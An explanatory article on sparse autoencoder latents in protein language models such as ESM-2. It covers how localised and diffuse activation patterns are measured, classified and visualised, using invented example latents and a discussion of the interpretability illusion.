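# Localised and diffuse latent activations in protein and other sequence models, and what a diffuse pattern says about a latent's meaning

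## What does it mean for a latent to fire at a residue?

A protein language model is a neural network trained on the amino-acid sequences of proteins, much as a text model is trained on sentences. The network represents each position in a protein as a list of numbers, which is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few parts, called latents, from a catalogue of thousands. A latent "fires", or is active, at a position when its value there is above zero.

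In the proteins where it fires, a localised latent fires at one or a few positions, or in one short stretch, while a diffuse latent fires at most positions of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), an early application of SAEs to a protein model, found the whole range, from latents that pick out single amino acids across many proteins to latents that respond to complete sequences of particular protein families. A diffuse latent could be an abstract label for the whole protein, or a weak latent that fires on nearly everything. Whether either reading is right depends on what the number at each position represents and which patterns the autoencoder's training permits.

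### From a protein chain to a vector at each residue

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one per amino acid. A fragment of insulin, for example, is written MALWMRLLPLLA. A residue is one amino acid at one position in the chain. Each residue is a token, the unit a protein language model takes in, just as a word or a piece of a word is a token for a text model.

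Much of the work on protein latents uses ESM-2, a model that Lin, Akin and colleagues introduced in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*. Its training is a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The procedure hides about 15% of the residues at random, as Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) explain in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, and the model predicts the missing amino acids from those that remain. If $s_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$ and $M$ is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

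$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(s_i \mid s_{\setminus M}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to the right amino acids. No biologist's labels enter into it. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* puts the training data at roughly 65 million distinct sequences, and the range of ESM-2 models at 8 million to 15 billion parameters.

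ESM-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update one vector per residue. Each vector has 320 numbers in the smallest version, which has six layers, and 1,280 in the 650-million-parameter version. Part of each update is attention, which computes a weight for every pair of residues and uses those weights to mix in information from both sides of the chain. After a few layers, the vector at residue 40 may carry information about residue 210, or about what sort of protein this is.

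When a latent fires at residue 40, it is responding to the vector at that position. That vector can depend on the entire chain, so the latent may be responding to information from elsewhere in the protein. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, but only marginally on similar structures in proteins outside the family. The firing is confined to one stretch, but its strength depends on which protein the stretch belongs to.

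### What the autoencoder computes

One could try to interpret each coordinate of the vectors, which is a neuron of the model. Simon and Zou checked the neurons against Swiss-Prot, a curated database of protein annotations. In the smallest ESM-2, at most 46 neurons per layer matched an annotated concept well, compared with up to 2,548 SAE latents. Part of that gap is due to size, since each layer has 320 neurons and the autoencoder had 10,240 latents, so the shares are about 14% and 25%. The number of distinct concepts matched is more telling, at 15 for neurons and 143 for latents. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the result, the matches to these biological concepts disappeared, although hundreds of latents for individual amino acid types remained. They attribute the neurons' poor results to superposition, in which a network stores several unrelated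 concepts on the same neurons.

An SAE tries to undo this. Let $x_i$ be the model's vector at residue $i$. In the plain form that *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* sets out, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x_i) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x_i - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_i = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x_i) + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a constant offset $b$ from the vector $x_i$, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Entry $r$ of the output $f(x_i)$ is the activation of latent $r$ at residue $i$. The decoder has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in the model's own vector space. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation and adds the results to get $\hat{x}_i$, which should be close to $x_i$.

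With thousands of latents and only a few hundred coordinates to rebuild, there are many ways to get a good reconstruction, and most of them would use a large number of latents at once. The loss therefore has a second term. Setlur and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x_i) \rVert_1.$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations at that residue, since none of them is negative. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

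Adams and colleagues use a more direct method called TopK. They drop the penalty, keep the $k$ largest latents at each residue and set all the others to zero:

$$z_i = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x_i - b_{\text{pre}})\big).$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. Several of their autoencoders for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 have 4,096 latents with $k = 64$. Newer autoencoders are larger but no less sparse. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder for a 6-billion-parameter model that expands 2,560 numbers per residue into 16,384 latents and also keeps exactly 64.

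A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, so it exists by construction and has a value at every residue, even if that value is nearly always zero. A concept, such as "belongs to a zinc finger", is a property of the protein that somebody proposes after looking at where the latent fires. Many papers use the word "feature" for both. Adams and colleagues call the unit a "latent" to distinguish it from the concept.

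The distinction matters when describing spread, because a latent and its proposed concept can differ in extent. One of Simon and Zou's latents is localised, firing at two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, although the domain is hundreds of residues long. In their test set, the latent never fired outside such a domain, but it fired at only 1.1% of the residues that carry the domain label.

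### A limit on rows, none on columns

Running the autoencoder over a whole protein produces a table with one row per residue and one column per latent. With the 4,096-latent autoencoder, the table for a 300-residue protein has about 1.2 million cells. TopK leaves 64 non-zero cells in each row, for a total of 19,200, or 1.6% of the table.

The rule caps how many latents fire at one residue (a row of the table), but not how many residues one latent fires at (a column). The 19,200 active cells could be spread evenly, so that every latent fires at four or five residues. The rule would also allow the same 64 latents to fire at all 300 residues while the other 4,032 never fire. Whether a latent ends up localised or diffuse depends on what helps to rebuild the vectors.

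Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the same asymmetry for text models. He treats sparsity as a limit on the total number of matches between tokens and latents. TopK is one way to enforce this limit, by matching each token with a fixed number of latents. His "Feature Choice" variant instead limits each latent to the $m$ tokens in a batch on which it scores highest.

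The L1 penalty is slightly different, because a wide pattern does increase it. Summed over a protein, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the total of every cell in the table, so a latent that fires at 285 residues adds to it 285 times. But there is no limit on how many residues a latent can fire at, and firing at residue 41 adds the same amount whether or not the latent also fired at residue 40. If firing there lowers the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty, training favours it. The penalty can also suppress weak directions, which affects spread indirectly. BatchTopK, another common variant, sets the number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so some rows can have more than others, but it does not restrict columns either.

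A standard autoencoder has no information about which residues are neighbours. Simon and Zou shuffled residues within groups of 1,000 proteins before training, so each training batch mixed positions from many chains. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, note that standard SAEs encode each token independently, even though the vectors they encode already contain context. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses this as a statistical assumption that the number of active latents at each position comes from one fixed distribution, independently of every other position. If a latent fires smoothly along a chain, the smoothness must come from the model's vectors, because the autoencoder's objective does not reward it.

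Two newer designs, both for text models, link a latent's activations at neighbouring tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a training term that pushes a chosen group of latents towards similar values at adjacent tokens. Luo and colleagues instead give each latent a learned coefficient that determines how much of its past activation carries over to the next token.

Training can also limit how far a latent's activation spreads. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, did this for images with a rule called spatial sparsity, which keeps only each unit's largest value across all the positions of an image during training. Applied to proteins, this rule would let each latent fire at only one residue per chain, so diffuse latents could hardly form. Their other rule, lifetime sparsity, keeps only the top few percent of a unit's activations across a batch. Like Ayonrinde's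 restriction, it limits spread less because it caps only how often a latent fires overall, so a latent could still fire along the full length of a handful of proteins and nowhere else.

Setlur and colleagues report that their latents fire at roughly 1% of the residues in a given protein. Because only a few latents fire at each residue, the average has to be about that low however the activations are spread among individual latents, so the figure is not evidence that diffuse latents are absent.

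### Distributed over positions or over neurons

"Local" and "distributed" also have an older meaning, unrelated to positions in a sequence. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when the network has one computing element for each entity it represents. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many elements, and each element takes part in many patterns.

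Olah (2023), in an informal note also titled *Distributed Representations*, argues that this older sense mixes two ideas, composition and superposition. His example is coloured shapes. A purely local code has a separate neuron for every pair of colour and shape, such as "red circle". With composition, a network has one neuron for red and another for circle, and activates both to represent a red circle. In the extreme case of superposition, it assigns each coloured shape an arbitrary on-off pattern over a few neurons, as a computer assigns binary codes to letters.

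Whether a latent is localised or diffuse depends on its values across the many vectors of a chain, not on the coordinates of a single vector. Its spread over positions can vary independently of its spread over neurons. A latent that fires at a single residue usually has a decoder column with weight on many neurons, so it is localised over positions but distributed over neurons. Conversely, a single neuron can be active at every residue of a protein.

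### Three invented latents

The later comparisons use an invented example of 10,000 proteins, each 300 residues long. Of these, 100 belong to one family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. Activations are on the scale that Simon and Zou use, where 1 is the latent's highest value in a reference set of proteins. The reference set in this example is separate and larger, so a latent may stay far below 1 in all 10,000 proteins.

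| Invented latent | Residues at which it fires, in a protein where it fires | Activation at those residues | Proteins in which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 300 | 0.9 | the 100 family members only |
| B | 285 of 300 | 0.05 | 9,000 of the 10,000 |
| C | 285 of 300 | 0.9 | the 100 family members only |

Latent A is localised, while B and C are diffuse. Within a protein, B and C would look alike in a drawing that marked only the residues where a latent is active. But C firing is enough to place a protein in the family, whereas B firing tells a biologist almost nothing because it happens in nine proteins out of ten. In this respect C is like A, which fires in exactly the same 100 proteins and identifies the family just as reliably from two residues.

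All three are compatible with the sparsity rule. In an autoencoder with $k = 64$, each takes up at most one of the 64 places at any residue, whether it is active at 200 of the 3 million positions, like A, or at about 2.6 million, like B.

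## How is a latent's spread along a sequence measured?

The simplest measure of spread is coverage, the share of positions in one sequence at which a latent is active. If $a_i$ is the latent's activation at residue $i$ of a chain with $L$ residues, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : a_i > 0\}}{L}.$$

In the invented example, latent A has a coverage of 2/300, or 0.67%, and B and C each have 285/300, or 95%.

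These figures count only proteins in which the latent fires. Corpus density is the share of all positions in a whole dataset at which the latent is active, including the proteins where it is silent. When all the proteins have the same length, the two measures have a simple relation:

$$\text{corpus density} = (\text{share of proteins in which it fires}) \times (\text{mean coverage in those proteins}).$$

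This gives 90% × 95% = 85.5% for B, 1% × 95% = 0.95% for C, and about 0.007% for A. C is therefore diffuse within a sequence but rare in the corpus. It is rarer than the average latent, which has a corpus density of 1.6% in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents and $k = 64$. Researchers who study text models often call a latent dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and by that standard only B is dense.

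Corpus density alone is a poor measure of spread within a protein. A latent that fired at three residues in every one of the 10,000 proteins would have a density of 1%, almost the same as C's. Separating these cases takes two numbers, which is why Simon and Zou plot each latent on two axes. The horizontal axis is how common the latent is across proteins. They describe the vertical axis as activation strength within a protein, but reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, took it to be the average share of the protein that the latent activates on, and asked for a clearer explanation. A and C both reach 0.9 in 1% of proteins, so they would be at the same point if the axis shows strength, but far apart if it shows coverage.

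*ESMC SAE Features*, a public catalogue of about 16,400 latents from a newer protein model, lists each latent's frequency in UniRef90, a large database of protein sequences. The frequencies run from 1.4 million to 208 million and appear to count sequences, not residues. Such a count would also be the same for A and C. The catalogue has a separate written description of each latent's activation pattern.

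### Weak and strong activations

Coverage counts an activation of 0.001 the same as one of 0.9. Hurley and Rickard (2008) raise this objection to plain counts in signal processing in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, and consider such counts useless when the data are noisy. The usual fix is to count only values above a cut-off, but then the result depends on the cut-off.

The effective number of positions avoids a cut-off by weighting positions by their activation:

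$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

If a latent fires at $m$ positions with the same activation $h$, the effective number is $(mh)^2/(mh^2) = m$. It is $1.8^2/1.62 = 2$ for A and 285 for both B and C. Because $h$ cancels, the effective number is no better than coverage for distinguishing B from C.

The effective number of positions is useful when activations are uneven. For example, another latent might fire in the same 100 proteins as C, at 0.9 on two residues and at 0.01 on 283 others. Its coverage is 95%, but its effective number of positions is $4.63^2/1.648$, or about 13.

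| Invented latent | Peak activation | Coverage | Effective positions | Corpus density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.67% | 2 | 0.007% |
| B | 0.05 | 95% | 285 | 85.5% |
| C | 0.9 | 95% | 285 | 0.95% |
| Uneven | 0.9 | 95% | 13 | 0.95% |

The effective number is the inverse square of one of the fifteen sparsity measures that Hurley and Rickard compare. They test each measure against six properties. One, Cloning, requires that joining a list to a copy of itself leaves its sparsity unchanged. Another, Babies, requires that adding zeros makes a list more sparse. The effective number has neither property, since it doubles when the list is doubled and stays the same when a protein gains residues where the latent is inactive. That is reasonable for a count, but it makes proteins of different lengths hard to compare. Dividing by $L$ gives it both properties and turns it into a share of the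 sequence, like coverage.

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, has all six properties. It is 0 when all entries are equal and close to 1 when one entry holds nearly all of the total. For a latent with $m$ equal activations it equals $1 - m/L$, which is 0.993 for A and 0.05 for B and C. The uneven latent scores 0.41, roughly midway between them, but its effective number is much closer to A's. This is because the Gini index gives more weight to small values, so a faint background affects it more.

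### Order along the chain

Shuffling the residues doesn't change any of these measures, a property Hurley and Rickard require of any sparsity measure. But in a protein, it matters whether the active residues are next to each other. The length of the longest active stretch captures part of this.

Some of Simon and Zou's latents fire on the glycine at every third position of collagen-like regions. In a 300-residue chain made entirely of these repeats, such a latent would fire at 100 residues. A latent that fired with equal strength on 100 consecutive residues would have the same coverage (33%) and effective number of positions (100), but its longest stretch would be 100 residues, compared with 1 for the glycine latent.

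Small changes in activation can greatly change the longest stretch. A single residue below the cut-off in the middle of a long stretch halves its length. If C's 15 silent residues are all at the ends of the chain, its longest stretch is 285 residues. If they are evenly spaced, they split the pattern into 16 stretches of about 18 residues each, although C still covers 95% of the protein.

### From measurements to classes

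Adams and colleagues sort latents by activation pattern, using rules that combine stretch length, coverage and spacing. They apply the rules to a latent's top sequences, where its activation is highest. In the table below, "strongest stretch" means the unbroken run of active residues with the highest activation in a sequence, and the median is over sequences.

| Class | Median length of strongest stretch | Other conditions |
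|---|---|---|
| Periodic | under 10 | more than 10 active stretches per sequence, and over half of the distances between activations take the same two values |
| Point | 1 | none |
| Short motif | above 1 and under 20 | mean coverage under 80% |
| Medium motif | at least 20 and under 50 | mean coverage under 80% |
| Long motif | at least 50 and under 300 | mean coverage under 80% |
| Whole | any | mean coverage over 80% |
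| Other | any | fits none of the rules above |

The paper labels a latent "dead" if it never fires on the test sequences, and "not enough data" if it fires on fewer than five of them. It calls one class "domain" in the main text and "whole" in the appendix. "Whole" is clearer, since a domain in biology is often only part of a protein.

B and C are both "whole" latents. A is a "point" latent if its two residues are separated and a "short motif" latent if they are adjacent.

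Adams and colleagues separately test whether a latent identifies a protein family. For each latent, they find the sequence with the highest activation and look up its family in InterPro, a database that groups related proteins. They then predict that a protein belongs to that family whenever the latent's activation passes a cut-off. They scale activations to a common range, try cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and keep the one with the highest F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged proteins that belong to the family) and recall (the share of family members that the latent flags). They call a latent "family-specific" if its F1 is above 0.7 on held-out proteins. The proteins come from Swiss-Prot, clustered at 30% sequence identity so that near-copies do not inflate the score.

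A and C both flag all 100 family members and nothing else, so each has an F1 of 1. B never reaches the lowest cut-off, so it flags nothing. Even if any activation above zero counted, B would flag 9,000 proteins, of which at most 100 are family members, for an F1 of about 0.02. Together, the two tests separate all three latents. A is localised and family-specific, C is "whole" and family-specific, and B is "whole" but not family-specific.

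The family test is narrow because it considers only one family per latent. A latent that responded equally to two unrelated families of the same size would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.67. It would fail the test even though its firing would narrow a protein down to two families.

### How the classes vary with layer and training

Adams and colleagues compared layers of ESM-2 using their 4,096-latent autoencoders. Earlier layers had more latents that fire over long unbroken stretches, while later layers had more that fire over short ones. The number of family-specific latents peaked in the early-to-middle layers and then declined. Adams and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in computing the model's output, for which short and specific activations may be more useful.

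A faint activation lengthens a stretch as much as a strong one, so the class counts do not show whether the long patterns in early layers resemble B or C.

They also varied $k$ in autoencoders with about 8,000 latents at layer 24, and a smaller $k$ gave more family-specific latents. They tentatively suggest that family membership is among the most useful signals for rebuilding the vectors, so latents that carry it remain when only a few can fire.

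With $k$ fixed at 64, enlarging the dictionary (the autoencoder's full set of latents) increased the number of family-specific latents but left the mix of activation patterns largely the same. Adams and colleagues had expected the mix to shift. Some of the increase in family-specific latents may reflect having more latents of every kind, since they report the number of these latents and not their share of the dictionary.

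The stable mix of classes suggests that larger dictionaries make latents fire in fewer proteins without making them much more localised, though the classes are too coarse to settle this. Doubling the dictionary at fixed $k$ halves the average corpus density, because the same 64 activations per residue are divided among twice as many latents. Each latent could be firing at fewer residues within a protein or in fewer proteins. If the patterns within proteins stay about the same, most of the drop must come from firing in fewer proteins.

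### What can move a latent to another class

The published rules give no minimum activation, so B and C fall into the same class even though C is 18 times as strong. A cut-off of 0.1 would separate them, leaving B with no active residues and C with all 285. It would also reduce the uneven latent from 285 active residues to 2 and move it from "whole" to "point" or "short motif".

Other papers on protein latents use cut-offs, but the cut-offs differ. To match latents to database annotations, Simon and Zou try cut-offs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and keep the one that gives the best F1 for each pair of latent and concept. The same latent can therefore have different sets of active residues for different concepts. Setlur and colleagues fix a cut-off for each latent in some of their tests and search over a range in others. Coverage figures from different papers can be compared only if the papers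 use comparable cut-offs.

The choice of sequences can matter just as much. Adams and colleagues describe many family-specific latents that fire strongly in one family and weakly in most other proteins. Suppose a latent covers 95% of each of 100 family members, and also fires weakly at 3 of 300 residues in each of 2,000 other proteins. Its top sequences are all family members, so its class is "whole". Averaged over all 2,100 proteins in which it fires, its coverage is only 5.5%. Both figures are correct, but the top sequences show only the latent's strongest activations, and the average is closer to what a biologist would usually see when it fires.

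A latent's category also depends on protein length. A latent that fires on a 40-residue stretch is a "medium motif" if its top sequences are 300 residues long, but "whole" if they are 45 residues long. A 320-residue stretch in a 500-residue protein is too long for "long motif" and covers too little of the protein for "whole", so the latent is classed as "other".

The "point" class also includes latents that are not localised. A latent that fires on a common amino acid might be active at 30 isolated, irregularly spaced residues of a 300-residue protein. It is classed as a "point" latent because its strongest stretch is one residue long, even though it fires all along the chain.

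### Neighbours in the sequence and in the folded protein

A protein chain folds, so two residues a hundred positions apart in the sequence can touch in the folded structure. If a latent fires on both, its activations look scattered along the chain but are close together in space. None of the measures above can detect this, because they use no information about the fold.

Simon and Zou use structures predicted by AlphaFold to measure how a latent's activation is spread along the sequence and in space. They take proteins in which the latent's activation exceeds 0.6 and find the residue where it is highest. They then compute the mean activation of residues within two positions of that peak along the sequence, and separately of residues within 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres) of it in space.

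A latent could have high averages just because it fires at many residues, so the test needs a baseline. Simon and Zou shuffle the activations within each protein five times and average the results. Shuffling changes where the activations fall, but not how many there are or how strong they are. They repeat this for up to 100 proteins per latent and leave out latents with fewer than 25 suitable proteins. They then compare the real and shuffled averages with a paired t-test and compute Cohen's d, which is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation. InterPLM's online viewer shows the latents that pass the test for spatial clustering, coloured by the ratio of the spatial effect to the sequence effect.

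The ratio is needed because the sequence and spatial neighbourhoods overlap. Adjacent residues in a chain are only about 3.8 ångströms apart, so if a latent fires on a short run of residues, its activations will also cluster in space.

Suppose A's two active residues are far apart in the sequence but in contact in the fold. Both averages exclude the peak residue, so the sequence average is 0. If seven residues lie within 6 ångströms of the peak and one of them is the other active residue, the spatial average is 0.9/7, or 0.13. After shuffling, either average would be about 0.003. The test therefore classifies A as clustered in space but not in sequence.

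The test is much less informative for diffuse latents. B never passes 0.6 in the 10,000 proteins, so it is excluded at the start. C passes, but nearly all its residues are active, so shuffling barely changes the pattern. If its inactive residues are at the ends of the chain, the real sequence average is 0.9 and the shuffled one is about 0.855. A gap that small can still be statistically significant if it recurs across many proteins. With five shuffles each in 100 proteins, Cohen's d for C would be about 1, which is large by the usual convention. Neither a small p-value nor a large Cohen's d is therefore evidence that a latent is localised.

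Setlur and colleagues also shuffle within proteins, but to test whether the local shape of the protein's backbone predicts where a latent fires. Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores roughly the share of residues where the latent is active. Their latents fire at about 1% of residues, so even a weak association can beat the chance score of about 0.01. In the last layer of the smallest ESM-2, about 94% of latents had a significant association with backbone shape, but about 92% of those scored below 0.3. For a latent with C's coverage, random guessing would score about 0.95 in the proteins where the latent fires. A score of 0.9 would therefore be excellent for A but worse than chance for C.

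## How are the two patterns drawn, and how can the pictures mislead?

Researchers usually look at a latent before they measure it, often in an online viewer with a page for each latent. The simplest drawing is a row of bars along the chain, one per residue, whose heights show the activation. Simon and Zou's InterPLM dashboard uses the amino-acid letters as bars. On a fixed scale from 0 to 1, A appears as two tall letters, C as an almost unbroken row of tall letters, and B as a row of letters too small to read.

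InterProt, the viewer that Adams and colleagues built, aligns the sequences on which a latent is most active, so that matching residues in related proteins share a column. Latent A would appear as two coloured columns, so a biologist could see that it fires at the same sites in every relative. Latent C would colour almost the whole alignment. Latent B's top sequences would probably come from many unrelated families, so they would have few matching residues to align.

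Both viewers also colour the folded protein. InterPLM uses darker pink for stronger activation, and InterProt uses a scale from blue (no activation) to red. Geopedia, the viewer that accompanies Setlur and colleagues' work, also shows activations on the structures of a latent's top proteins.

These drawings show one latent in a few proteins. To compare many latents, InterPLM uses a scatter plot of how common each latent is against how strongly it fires. Adams and colleagues also draw a histogram for a single latent, showing its peak activation in each protein where it fires.

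| View | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, fixed scale | two tall bars | 285 barely visible bars | 285 tall bars |
| Aligned top sequences | two coloured columns | faint colour, poor alignment | almost solid colour |
| 3D structure | one or two coloured spots | faint tint all over | strong colour all over |
| Scatter of frequency and strength | rare and strong | common and weak | rare and strong |
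| Histogram of peaks | 100 proteins at 0.9 | 9,000 proteins at 0.05 | 100 proteins at 0.9 |

The last two views cannot separate A from C, because they use only the peak in each protein. The first three separate A from C, but they distinguish B from C only by height or shade, both of which depend on the scale.

### From the chain to the fold

Suppose a latent fires at residues 31–33, 88–90, 154–156 and 241–243, which line a single binding pocket once the protein folds. A bar plot shows four small clusters scattered over two-thirds of the chain, while the 3D view shows one compact patch. Adams and colleagues found real latents of this kind for bonds between two cysteines, which can be far apart in the sequence.

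C cannot look compact on the folded protein, because it is active at 95% of the residues. Intermediate cases are harder to judge by eye. If a latent fired at a random half of the residues, most of those residues would touch another active one, and they could look like a patch. The shuffling test described earlier guards against this mistake. A single drawing also hides residues at the back of the protein or buried inside it.

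The structures in these viewers are mostly AlphaFold predictions, so a patch could appear only because the predicted fold is wrong. Setlur and colleagues repeated their geometric analysis for seven proteins with experimentally determined structures, and the scores changed by at most about 0.03. That is reassuring, though seven is a small sample.

When several latents share a label, drawing them on the same protein can show how they differ. Setlur and colleagues did this for four latents whose best database label was the same ATPase domain. One fires on the first and last thirds of a helix-rich region, one on the middle third, one on the connecting segments, and one on the next group of helices. None of them covers the whole domain, although a reader might assume from the label that each does.

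### Similarity between positions

Another kind of picture leaves out the latents and compares the model's own vectors at every pair of residues. First subtract the mean vector of the protein, $\bar{x}$, from the vector at each residue and scale the result to length 1. The similarity of residues $i$ and $j$ is then

$$u_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert}, \qquad G_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j.$$

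The table of all these values is called a Gram matrix. Its image has one pixel for each pair of residues, with values from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). A latent that fires on two stretches of the chain tends to produce a grid, with a bright square for each stretch and two more where the rows for one stretch meet the columns for the other.

In the Gram matrix for the 300-million-parameter version of ESM-C, a newer protein model, long alpha helices appear as diagonal stripes seven residues apart. Seven residues is about two turns of a helix, so residues at that distance face the same way. A plot of a single latent might show it firing at every seventh residue, but you would need to find a separate latent for each of the other positions in the cycle to see the whole pattern. The Gram matrix shows the whole pattern at once, although it does not identify the latents involved.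 In a transport protein built from two similar halves, it also shows a long stripe that pairs residues in one half with their counterparts in the other.

If the two halves were identical, even a trivial model that gave each distinct run of six amino acids its own random vector would produce such a stripe. The stripe therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned about the halves.

The view also shows diffuse latents poorly, because subtracting the mean removes most of their contribution. C adds 0.9 units of its decoder direction at 285 of 300 residues, so the mean contains 0.855 units. After the subtraction, 0.045 units remain at each active residue and −0.855 at each of the 15 silent ones. C's silent residues would stand out far more than its active ones, and a latent that fired equally at every residue would not show up at all.

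### Scale

Plotting software often scales a plot so that the tallest bar reaches the top. This divides B's 285 values of 0.05 by 0.05 and C's 285 values of 0.9 by 0.9, so both plots show 285 bars of height 1 and a reader cannot tell them apart. On a 3D structure, a colour scale that runs from each protein's lowest activation to its highest has the same effect.

Simon and Zou's fixed scale, based on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, avoids this, but the choice of reference set still matters. If the reference set were the 10,000 proteins of the invented example, B's 0.05 would become 1, and B would look as strong as C in 9,000 of them. An outlier can make a latent look weaker. If the reference set gained one protein on which C was ten times as strong as its previous maximum, C's usual 0.9 would shrink to 0.09. Because every latent peaks at 1, the scale also no longer shows whether one latent is stronger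 than another in the model's own units.

### Thresholds

Many figures leave out activations below some cut-off to reduce clutter. As with the uneven latent, this can make a diffuse pattern look localised.

A cut-off that adapts to each latent can mislead in other ways. To train the classifiers behind their geometric annotations, Setlur and colleagues collect a latent's non-zero activations in the sampled proteins and count a residue as active only if its activation is above the 80th percentile of those values. This suits their aim of predicting where a latent fires most strongly, but it discards about four-fifths of the positions where the latent fires, whether its pattern is localised or diffuse.

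Suppose the activations of the invented latents vary slightly around their stated values. The rule keeps 5,700 of C's 28,500 non-zero activations across its 100 proteins. That is an average of 57 residues per protein, so a figure drawn with this cut-off would show 19% coverage instead of 95%. The rule keeps 40 of A's 200 non-zero activations, so at least 60 of the 100 family members would appear to have no active residues. For the uneven latent, with two strong residues and 283 faint ones, the rule would also keep about 57 residues per protein, and all but two of them would be faint.

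### Top examples

Simon and Zou illustrate each latent on proteins where it reaches its maximum, and InterProt shows the most-activating sequences. Selecting proteins this way hides weak firing in others. For example, if a latent fired like C in the 100 family members and like B in 8,900 other proteins, its top hundred sequences would look exactly like C's. The histogram of peaks would show the difference as a tall bar at 0.05 that is missing from C's histogram.

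Many family-specific latents in ESM-2 fire weakly on most sequences, so a biologist who has seen only the top examples may take any firing as a sign of the family.

### The interpretability illusion

Top examples can also suggest a meaning that does not hold up on other data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, an early language model for text, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took BERT's final-layer vector for a whole sentence and looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron.

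In a set of questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out objects, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list of top sentences suggested a clear meaning on its own, but the three meanings were unrelated.

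To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether these were top examples or a random draw. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for neurons, 14% of the randomly drawn sets, and 82% of the top-example sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A readable pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. On average, the neurons had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

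Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one dataset to another. Similar sentences also lie close together in that space, so the sentences at one extreme often resemble each other whatever the direction stands for. Finally, some annotators see patterns much more readily than others.

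In any one dataset, about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs they tested had a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. For 1.9% of pairs, the trend held in all four datasets. They did not conclude that directions are meaningless, but they advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

The experiment used neurons and whole sentences, so its percentages do not apply to SAE latents in proteins. But a latent's top examples in Swiss-Prot may still not represent its behaviour elsewhere, because Swiss-Prot contains only proteins that curators have reviewed.

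One latent of an autoencoder for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, had become known as a detector of prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it had a noisy background or fired sparsely in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was close to the 0.680 of a classifier trained on Evo 2's own vectors. So the interpretation was broadly right, but a figure showing only one of the clean genomes would have made the latent look much cleaner than it is. The true score may be somewhat higher, because Lindsey and colleagues also found 22 likely prophages missing from the reference annotations.

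### Beyond the top examples

Later work on text models has mostly responded by showing examples from more of the activation range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test in which a language model sees five examples, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. The four activating examples all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so accuracy can be reported separately for weak and strong activations.

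Top examples are often so similar that a language model asked to explain them describes the exact wording they share. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) therefore adds five random activating examples to the top five. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the non-zero activations, and tests the resulting explanations on separate articles that include inactive examples. Simon and Zou had already sampled proteins across the activation range when they asked a language model to describe protein latents, and included ten proteins with no activation.

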